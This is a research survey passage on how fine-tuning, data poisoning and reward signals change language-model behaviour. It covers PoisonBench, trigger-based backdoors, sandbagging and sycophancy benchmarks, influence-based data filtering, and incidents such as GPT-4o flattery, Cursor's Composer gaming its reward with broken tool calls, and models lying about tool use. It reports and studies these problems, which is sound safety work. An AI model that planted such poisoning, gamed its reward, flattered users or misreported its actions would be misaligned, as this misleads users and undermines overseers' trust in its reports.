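Researchers have tested both refusals and values by training models on the Alpaca dataset, which allows a rough comparison. Cao and colleagues found that LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples raised chat models' compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that full training on Alpaca, with three passes through the data, raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 15 points. Refusals seem to have moved further with less training, but Bhatia and colleagues started with base models, which had no settled assistant behavior to lose.

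Fine-tuning on risky financial advice gave the opposite result. Rao, Gong and colleagues found that their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong change on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. By that measure, character was more fragile than refusals. The comparison is valuable because both tests used the same models, but one data set cannot establish a general ranking.

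The ranking also depends on the threshold for failure, as it did for the hypothetical behaviors A and B. A developer might reasonably set a much stricter threshold for recommending crimes in ordinary conversations than for no longer refusing harmful requests. For stances, it is unclear what would count as failure, since neither support nor opposition is the correct answer.

The available evidence does not show that values are generally more robust than other behaviors. Training on data that contradicts a model's stances can change them, and ordinary fine-tuning can remove a philosophy that was deliberately trained in, much as it weakens refusals. Factual beliefs seem to hold up better, but only in tests where the training data kept repeating the truth alongside the falsehood. A fair comparison would train copies of one finished assistant on several kinds of data, in varying amounts and with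 several random seeds, and measure stances, beliefs, character and refusals after every run.

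## Studies that test many behaviors in the same way

Ranking behaviors by fragility requires, at a minimum, testing them with the same models, amounts of data and scoring, and a few studies have done this. The largest fine-tuned 17 models and checked them for 16 kinds of misbehavior. Some behaviors changed more readily than others, and in one study the same two of four qualities were the hardest to damage in all 22 models. But the content of the training data usually mattered more than the choice of behavior. Details such as the trigger or the training method could also determine whether an attempt to change a behavior failed or almost completely succeeded.

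### Sixteen failure modes under one test

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 combinations of a model, a data set and a failure mode. The failure modes include sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), deception, power-seeking, excessive refusal and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Each of the 32 data sets has 1,000 examples. Ten each show one failure mode in one field, such as sycophantic business advice, and six contain accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two public fine-tuning collections, UltraChat and Dolci, and ten of these have examples of bad behavior mixed in.

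For each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer. In one question about sycophancy, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the idea. Each model answered every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning, and its score was the share of misaligned choices.

Almost any fine-tuning shifts these scores a little, and with 200 questions a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues therefore count a failure mode as having emerged only if it meets two conditions. The rise must be significant in a test that compares each question with itself before and after training (a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with p below 0.05). It must also exceed a floor that reflects ordinary drift:

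τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six factual data sets cause in the same model and failure mode. The researchers chose K for each model so that factual data sets left out of the calculation would exceed the floor at most 5% of the time. Suppose the six data sets raise a model's rate of sycophantic choices by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 3. The floor is then 1.3 points, so a rise from 3% to 4% would not count, but a rise to 5% could.

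This correction is a clear improvement on a simple before-and-after comparison, but it makes the count reflect how clearly a shift stands out from the floor more than how large the shift is. A failure mode that rises 3 points against a floor of 1 counts as emerged, while one that rises 6 points against a floor of 7 does not. Some models barely drift, so their floors are close to zero and even small shifts can count. Excluding the factual data sets, 15% of the emergences were shifts of less than one point.

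### The data set mattered most

Of the 2,336 combinations that the researchers used to build their forecasting method, 574 (25%) counted as emerged. They divided the variation in these yes-or-no outcomes among its sources:

| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | 8% |
| Data set | 33% |
| Model | 19% |
| Particular pairings of model and data set, plus noise | 40% |

The failure mode's 8% share is not negligible. It means that the failure modes' rates of emergence typically lay about 12 points above or below the average of 25%.

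The data set's share is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues calculated it from the average outcome for each pairing of a data set and a failure mode, so it reflects both how much harm each data set does overall and how much its effect varies across failure modes. They also fitted roughly 300 of these averages to the same 2,336 outcomes the averages were meant to explain, which would produce a share of about 13% even if the outcomes were random. And the share depends on which data sets they included. Their collection ranges from accurate astronomy answers to deliberate deception, and a collection of only corrupt data sets would probably produce a smaller share.

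Still, the finding is plausible, because data sets that caused one failure mode usually caused many. In GPT-4.1, each of the ten targeted data sets increased its intended failure mode the most but also increased others. This pattern of emergent misalignment makes the failure modes hard to separate. If bad data shifts a model's general character, 16 tests of misbehavior partly measure the same change.

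The amount of bad data seems to have mattered less than its kind. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of an UltraChat data set with sycophantic examples, and the share of failure modes that emerged rose only slightly between 0% and 50%. Even 500 sycophantic examples could still be harmful, because a yes-or-no count can stay level while the shifts behind it grow, and an average over 16 failure modes can hide a large change in sycophancy. The researchers also trained only two to four of their five strongest models on these mixtures. The design comes close to a dose-response curve, but the result gives no slope or threshold for any single behavior.

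### Forecasting failures before training

The benchmark tests whether anyone can predict these failures without training the model. Chen and colleagues measured forecasts mainly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random combination where the failure emerged than to a random one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. They showed 17 leading language models 100 training examples and a description of the model and failure mode, and these forecasters scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

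The researchers' own forecaster scored 0.80. In it, one language model samples 100 to 200 of the examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. Another uses the report to rate how coherently the data pushes a model toward each failure mode. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

- how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs
- the rating for that failure mode
- the data set's highest rating for any failure mode
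- the model's rate of misaligned choices before fine-tuning

The test used the five strongest models and nine data sets, none of which were used to build the forecaster. Other methods, such as the one in *From Data to Behavior*, rely on the model's internal activations, so they can't be used on models whose weights are private.

Breaking down the score gives some of the best evidence on whether behaviors differ in fragility. The next table shows the average AUROC when all comparisons are within a single failure mode or a single data set.

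| Information used | Within a failure mode | Within a data set |
|---|---|---|
| The failure mode's past rate of emergence | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Past rate and the model's score before training | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| All four numbers | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The past rate is the same for every data set, so choosing between data sets requires reading the data. But for a given data set, the past rate alone predicts fairly well which failure modes will emerge, even though it comes from other data sets and weaker models. Some failure modes therefore seem more fragile than others across many kinds of data. However, part of the difference could come from the questions, since each failure mode has its own set and some sets may be easier to get wrong.

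The forecaster is much worse at predicting differences between models. Three of its four numbers are the same for every model, and the fourth adds little. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a data set is.

### A mixed test of filtering

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. Their procedure forecasts which failure modes a data set will cause, has a language model remove the examples that show them, and repeats until no forecast exceeds its harmless baseline. It removed 244 of 1,000 UltraChat examples that had already passed a content filter. For comparison, the researchers deleted 244 examples at random. The table shows the rise in misaligned choices after fine-tuning, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failure modes, counting any decrease as zero.

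| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Filtering did better than random deletion on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. Random deletion nearly doubled the figure for Qwen3.5-4B, a larger change than the benefit of filtering, so differences between training runs may explain much of the table. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, a judge model rated concerning behavior on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

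The procedure worked better when there was more bad data to remove. After the researchers made 10% of the data sycophantic, filtering cut the rise in misaligned choices by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron 3 Super. The filter still missed most of the sandbagging examples in a mixed data set, although the forecasts raised the share it caught from 2% to 21%.

### Four goals for the same amount of poison

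Poisoning studies had compared several targets before this benchmark existed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned data was meant to teach one of four behaviors. For three of them, the model was to respond to a trigger by producing gibberish, repeating its prompt (which could leak confidential instructions) or complying with a harmful request. For the fourth, the model was to prefer one product to another or believe a false comparison, such as that California is larger than Texas, without any trigger.

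After supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, three of the four behaviors remained. The trigger produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Under a hand-written attack, models with more than a billion weights leaked more of their prompts than clean models did. The false beliefs and product preferences also persisted. The fourth behavior, compliance with harmful requests, did not consistently increase.

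That exception does not show that refusals are especially robust. The clean training included safe answers to harmful requests, so it worked against this goal more directly than against the others. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often into incoherent text that a safety classifier did not label as harmful. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn the behavior. Hu and colleagues planted harmful agent actions with the same share of poisoned data, and those actions did survive clean post-training.

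The researchers also tested only one amount of poison for every goal except gibberish. Gibberish persisted when poison made up 0.001% of the data, and it was about as common at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Prompt leaking and false beliefs might have equally low thresholds or much higher ones.

### A stable order in preference training

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared four qualities in 22 models with 500 million to 32 billion weights. They poisoned 5% of a public preference data set by adding a trigger to the prompt and labeling the answer that was worse on one quality as the better one. A reward model then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows how far the trigger lowered the score for the targeted quality.

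| Targeted quality | Average drop | Range across the 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.8 | 21.2–57.7 |
| Following instructions | 36.9 | 15.3–47.5 |
| Truthfulness | 11.9 | 1.9–20.1 |
| Honesty | 5.3 | 0.2–11.6 |

In every model, honesty fell least and truthfulness second least. The consistent order is good evidence that the difference isn't an accident of one model. It doesn't show that honesty itself is hard to damage, because the poisoned data may have been a weaker attack on honesty than on the other behaviors. Fu and colleagues preferred to swap pairs of answers with similar overall quality, and such answers may differ less in honesty than in helpfulness. The reward model may also be less sensitive to dishonesty than to unhelpfulness.

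In another experiment, they poisoned 3% of a different data set to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and found no such order. Llama-2-7b mentioned Starbucks in about 95% of answers after the trigger and Tesla in 4%, while Qwen-2.5-14b mentioned each in more than 70%. The choice of trigger also had a large effect. Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla in 5.6% of answers when the trigger was "What do you think?" and in 93.6% when it was "energy saving mode", a phrase that fits the surrounding text less well. Testing only the first trigger would suggest that this behavior is hard to plant.

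Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison between 0.01% and 5%. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8b, they fitted

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share of the data. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies f by about 4.2. For Phi-2, a smaller model, the factor is about 2.6. Because the growth is exponential, the initial slope would badly underestimate the effect of 5% poison.

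### One behavior under many conditions

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of behavior and varied almost everything else. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The poisoned examples trained the models to include a particular year, animal, place or name in their answers to one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, with no trigger apart from the task. Averaged over 16 versions of the poison, the attack succeeded on 38.8% of poems, and in 11 of the 12 models its best version exceeded 70%. The planted words appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

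Longer outputs were harder to poison. When each poisoned example mentioned the word once, success fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to dilution, since one word is a smaller part of a longer answer. To test this, they placed the word in the first fifth of each 1,000-word example. In one model, success rose from 13.2% to 45.6% when the word was a year and from 15.4% to 55.6% when it was a place. But placing it in the last fifth also raised success, to 32.2% and 43.8%. The word was equally diluted in all these examples, so a predictable position seems to make the pattern easier to learn.

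Other details of the poisoned data mattered as much. Mentioning a fixed word five times in each example instead of once raised the success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. Training on varied examples of a category worked well for years (77.9%) but poorly for people's names (12.7%), perhaps because years form a small, regular set. The success rate was lower on tasks that left the model less freedom, such as writing stories around given facts (12.3%). Model size had no significant effect after the researchers accounted for these factors.

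The training method had one of the largest effects. In three models, Sun and colleagues found that success averaged 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found the opposite for refusals, which dropped sharply under full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples but persisted under LoRA. The choice of method could therefore change which of the two behaviors appears more fragile. The comparison is rough, partly because Sun and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning than for LoRA, which could explain much of their result.

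The researchers repeated their main tests with three selections of training data on three models, and the ranking of the configurations stayed the same. They have much less evidence on the effect of the amount of poison. In one model, doubling the poison to 20 examples raised the success rate in seven of eight configurations, once from 4.8% to 28.6%, and lowered it in the eighth from 19.6% to 9.0%.

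### What a sensitivity map would record

None of these studies measured both a slope and a threshold for several behaviors under several kinds of data. Those measurements could form a sensitivity map, a table with a row for each behavior and a column for each kind of training data. Each cell would give the slope and threshold for the same model, trained by the same method.

Studies should measure the slope at small amounts of data, preferably in log-odds rather than percentage points, because log-odds take the starting rate into account. They should report the threshold as a range, from the largest amount of data at which every training run stayed within the limit to the smallest at which every run crossed it. Both figures require several seeds.

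Comparing amounts of data across studies also requires common units. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, while Sun and colleagues used ten examples containing about 3,000 tokens. Neither the number of examples nor their share of the data is the right measure for every behavior, so a map should record both, along with the number of tokens and weight updates.

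The harmless control data should be chosen as carefully as the harmful data. Chen and colleagues used factual questions and answers. That choice could matter a great deal for refusals, because Cao and colleagues found that training on general instructions did far more damage than training on math or medical questions. A control made of general instructions would set a higher baseline for damage, so fewer data sets would appear to weaken refusals. Including both kinds of control as columns would be best.

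The table below fills in the row for refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate line for each kind of data. The figures come from Guo and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Zhang, He and colleagues. "Empty" means that their experiments give no figure for that cell.

| Training data | Slope, in points of unsafe answers per 100 examples | Amount at which half the answers are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | Empty | At most 100 examples |
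| General instructions, full fine-tuning | Empty | At most 100 examples |
| General instructions, LoRA | −4 over the first 100 | At most 1,600 in some tests, more than 5,000 in others |
| Math problems, LoRA | Less than 0.1 over 1,600 | More than 1,600 examples |
| Bad advice on harmless subjects | Empty | Empty |
| False statements | Empty | Empty |
| One-sided opinions | Empty | Empty |

Refusals are among the most studied behaviors, but most cells in this row are empty or contain only a bound. The filled cells are based on different safety tests and numbers of seeds, which may explain why the thresholds for general instructions under LoRA disagree. In that setting, the slope does not predict the threshold.

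For a model of this size, it would be feasible to measure systematically how each behavior responds to different kinds and amounts of training data. Sun and colleagues report that each LoRA run takes about half an hour on one GPU. Testing ten kinds of data in six amounts with five seeds would take 300 runs, or about 150 GPU-hours if the runs were equally short. Researchers could test every behavior after each run, so adding more behaviors would require more testing but no more training.

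### Is "fragile behavior" well defined?

Calling a behavior fragile can be meaningful even if the data set matters more than the behavior, because behaviors can still rank in the same order across data sets. Suppose that harmless data moves behavior A by 2 points and behavior B by 0, while corrupt data moves A by 42 and B by 40. The data set accounts for more than 99% of the variation in these four numbers, yet A is more fragile than B in both cases.

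The ranking fails only if different data sets order the behaviors differently, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In AlignmentForecastBench, past rates of emergence predicted which failure modes would emerge on new data, and the order of honesty and truthfulness was the same in all the models that Fu and colleagues tested. But both results involve closely related behaviors and similar kinds of data. The order can change when the data are more varied. Training on Alpaca weakens refusals in many models, while training on the risky financial advice that Rao and colleagues used mainly affected answers to harmless questions.

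An average over data sets is therefore a poor definition of fragility, because it depends on which data sets are included. Hampel's gross-error sensitivity measures the worst case instead, and the equivalent for a language model is the most damaging cell in a behavior's row. For refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold in that cell is at most 100 examples. This figure matters to a developer who accepts data from strangers, but one who plans to train only on math problems can use the figure for math problems, which is far more reassuring.

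## Unplanned behavior changes in deployed models

Developers sometimes change a model's behavior without meaning to, and a few have published accounts of how it happened. OpenAI traced a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for playful writing, and a period of flattery to an update that gave users' ratings a larger role in training. OpenAI didn't intend either signal to produce these behaviors, so the cases are a useful check on experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model to show a behavior. They show that a model's style and agreeableness can shift across an entire product. They are much weaker evidence of how little data can cause such a shift, because OpenAI's accounts give neither the amount of data nor the results of a comparison run without the suspect signal.

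### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The level did not seem especially alarming at the time.

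Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time they were concentrated in Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which made its rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". That could explain some whimsy, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next.

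OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to compare the rewards for reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the audited data sets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with these words. Differences between tasks can't explain this, since the comparisons were within the same task. But the answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, so the audit does not prove that the words themselves raised the scores.

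OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet the habit spread to responses without that prompt. As training went on, mentions without the Nerdy prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. The change looks almost confined to Nerdy when measured in percentage points, but it is about as large in both conditions when measured in log-odds.

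In the released models, the habit reached people who had never chosen Nerdy, but far more weakly than the measurements during training would suggest. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under a personality called Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. The training measurements and the chart cover different prompts and different stretches of training, which may explain some of the gap.

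In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, contrasting clean examples tied a trait to its trigger. The goblin habit may have spread beyond Nerdy because training lacked such examples. The reward favored goblins under the Nerdy prompt but neither favored nor discouraged them elsewhere. OpenAI did not test this explanation, so it is speculation.

The habit could then pass to later models through model-written training data. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favors playful answers and some of those mention goblins, the demonstrations will too, and a model trained on them will mention goblins more often in its next round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics,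 but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

A loop like this can turn a slight preference into a large effect. If goblins appear in 1 answer out of 10,000 and each round raises the rate by half, ten rounds bring it to about 58 in 10,000. OpenAI's evidence for the loop is that the words appeared in the data. OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from the loop and how much came directly from the reward.

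### How well the fixes worked

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The personality had accounted for two thirds of the mentions, so a large drop was to be expected, and it required no change to the model's weights.

The habit remained in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after losing that personality. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction in Codex telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that removes this instruction for users who want the creatures back, so the company evidently thought the habit was still there.

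For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of the data. These are the fixes aimed at the cause, but the account gives no rates for a model trained with both changes from the start. The only measured successes came from changing what users could select, and they provide little evidence of how easily further training would remove the habit.

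### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

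OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on May 2. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (information kept from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

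A small shift in the balance between rewards can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have 30% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. If they have 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when ratings have one third of the weight. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update changed them.

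Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but combining them seems to have caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. Testing the changes in pairs, or leaving one out at a time, would have been more informative than testing each alone.

### Why the tests missed it

The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A trial with a small number of real users also went well, but it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are much the same kind of signal as the new reward. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well in such a trial whether or not its answers have improved.

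The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. They were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and several worried more about the model's tone. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later said this was the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals showed that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let personality problems block a release even when the metrics were good.

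The rollback was quick because the old weights still existed, so its speed does not show that the flattery would have been easy to train away. It also discarded whatever else the update had improved. The goblin tic was harder to remove because its cause went unnoticed for months, and by then model-written text with the same tic had entered the next model's training data.

### Broken tool calls in a coding assistant

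A third case had a narrower effect but a clearer cause. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on interactions with real users. According to a summary by daily.dev, it releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

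For example, suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a broken call scores 0 because the example is discarded. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model does better by making a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, the attempt is the better choice on the same task, since it still averages −0.6.

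Cursor also found that Composer had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower that reward. This behavior is harder to recognize as a fault than a broken tool call because asking a question is sometimes the right thing to do.

The broken calls came from discarding malformed examples during training. In supervised fine-tuning, this is usually routine cleaning, because the model never sees the discarded examples. In reinforcement learning, discarding a failure also removes its penalty. Counting the harmful examples that remained in Cursor's training data would not have revealed the problem.

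### What incidents leave out

None of these accounts reports training a second model in the same way but without the suspect signal, so it is hard to say how much of the change the signal caused. OpenAI's case about the goblins is strong because several observations agree, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 also differed from their predecessors in many other ways. Data for a controlled experiment already exists. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) sampled 10,000 user requests from a public collection, had a small model answer them in a nerdy persona with instructions to include a goblin, and kept only the answers that did. Training models on different amounts of this data could show how the amount affects how often they mention goblins. The experiment would still differ from what happened at OpenAI, where a reward only tended to favor mentions of creatures and no one had asked for them.

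A fine-tuning set contains a fixed number of examples, which a researcher can vary. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples, so the number with a given habit grows as the habit does. Even if OpenAI disclosed how many rewarded answers mentioned goblins, that number would be partly a result of the change as well as a cause. The breakdown points from poisoning experiments therefore have no direct counterpart here.

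A product can also change when its model does not. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained for about two months that its work had become worse. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that the complaints were justified but that the problems came from three faults in the surrounding software, not from the models. One bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Users could easily have mistaken this for the effect of bad training data.

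Even good measurements of a deployed model are difficult to interpret. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The rate of a typical behavior varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but the largest shifts tended to come with a new model. The table shows some of the differences between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

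| Behavior | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while presenting it as a search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Two of these rates more than tripled and one halved, but the study does not trace any of the changes to training data. The researchers replay real conversations up to a user's message and have a new model write the next response. Comparing two models on identical prompts in this way could help separate the effects of the model from those of its circumstances, but it would not identify which part of the training caused a difference. The simulation was also sometimes far off. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 incidents of the calculator behavior per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the actual rate.

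Published cases are also a biased sample, because developers can only explain what they notice and manage to trace. A habit of reasoning is harder to search for than a word like "goblin". In a cybersecurity exercise in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while dismissing evidence that they were real. Anthropic searched training data going back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of this biased reasoning and found no single root cause. If such habits usually have diffuse causes, the published cases will make model behavior look more sensitive to single training signals than it is.

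Other changes go unreported because nobody is looking for them, or because they are too rare to measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one incident in 200,000 messages. The study used conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when goblin mentions were increasing. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of undesired behavior and also searched for new kinds of misalignment, which did not include the goblin mentions. The only new kind they found was the calculator trick.

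## Using sensitivity estimates to choose training data

A developer who knows which training examples most affect a behavior should be able to change the behavior by changing those examples. A direct test is to score the examples by their estimated effect, remove or reweight some of them, retrain the model and measure the behavior again. This approach has worked mostly when the unwanted behavior came from one recognizable part of a small data set. On ordinary fine-tuning data, removing the highest-scoring examples has often changed the behavior no more than removing examples at random. Forecasts made before training are often right about the direction of a change but can be far off about its size.

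### One pipeline, from scores to retraining

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used training sets in which every example was bad, and asked which examples contributed most to emergent misalignment. The main experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, using LoRA.
2. They asked the resulting model 44 general questions, ten times each. Another model graded the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). About 45% scored below 3, which counted as misaligned.
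3. They combined the gradients of these answers, giving opposite signs to answers that were better and worse than the average for their question. This cancels whatever all the answers share, such as being in English, and leaves the changes in the weights that make answers more misaligned.
4. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example pushed the weights that way.
5. They removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring 20% of the examples and retrained the model 12 times, varying the starting weights of the LoRA layers and the order of the data.

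Removing the fifth of the examples scored as most influential lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth scored as least influential raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed it. The scores therefore help identify which examples contribute more to misalignment, but a developer who used them would still have a badly misaligned model, because the remaining examples were bad too.

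The differences were larger when the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points below. Part of this gap may exist because some examples are better than others at teaching any behavior. Models trained on only the least influential fifth also gave bad advice less often on the training subject, in slightly under 80% of answers instead of about 95%.

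The researchers could not explain why some examples had more influence than others. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by a judge's ratings of such qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

The most influential examples also differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model were more strongly correlated, at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked worse than using OLMo's own, so a developer would ideally recompute the scores for each new model.

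### Separating bad examples from good ones

Real data sets usually mix good and bad examples. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested data sets of opinions, medical advice, code or math solutions, each half benign and half misaligned. Ordinary influence scores depend on a particular test answer, so they tend to favor training examples that share its wording. Concept Influence instead measures an example's effect on a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil.

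The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on these mixtures, and a judge rated how evil or sycophantic their answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Retraining on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 for the whole mixture and roughly ten times higher for the selected examples, which is still low.

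Kowal and colleagues also tried the vector filter, a method that uses much less compute and needs no gradients. It scores an example by how strongly its activations point in the direction of the trait. This worked well for opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions, but it sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples among the math mistakes.

For openly bad data, having a model read the examples may work as well as using sensitivity estimates such as EK-FAC. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, and an existing classifier of harmful text told them apart almost perfectly. Filtering with the classifier changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC.

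Rosser and Lee compared several standard attribution methods in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. To check that the methods could work, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, then retrained.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
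|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe for the behavior | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely improved on random removal, while the language model found nearly all the risky examples. Influence functions are therefore hard to justify for finding data whose faults are visible in the text. They may have an advantage in finding harmful data that looks benign.

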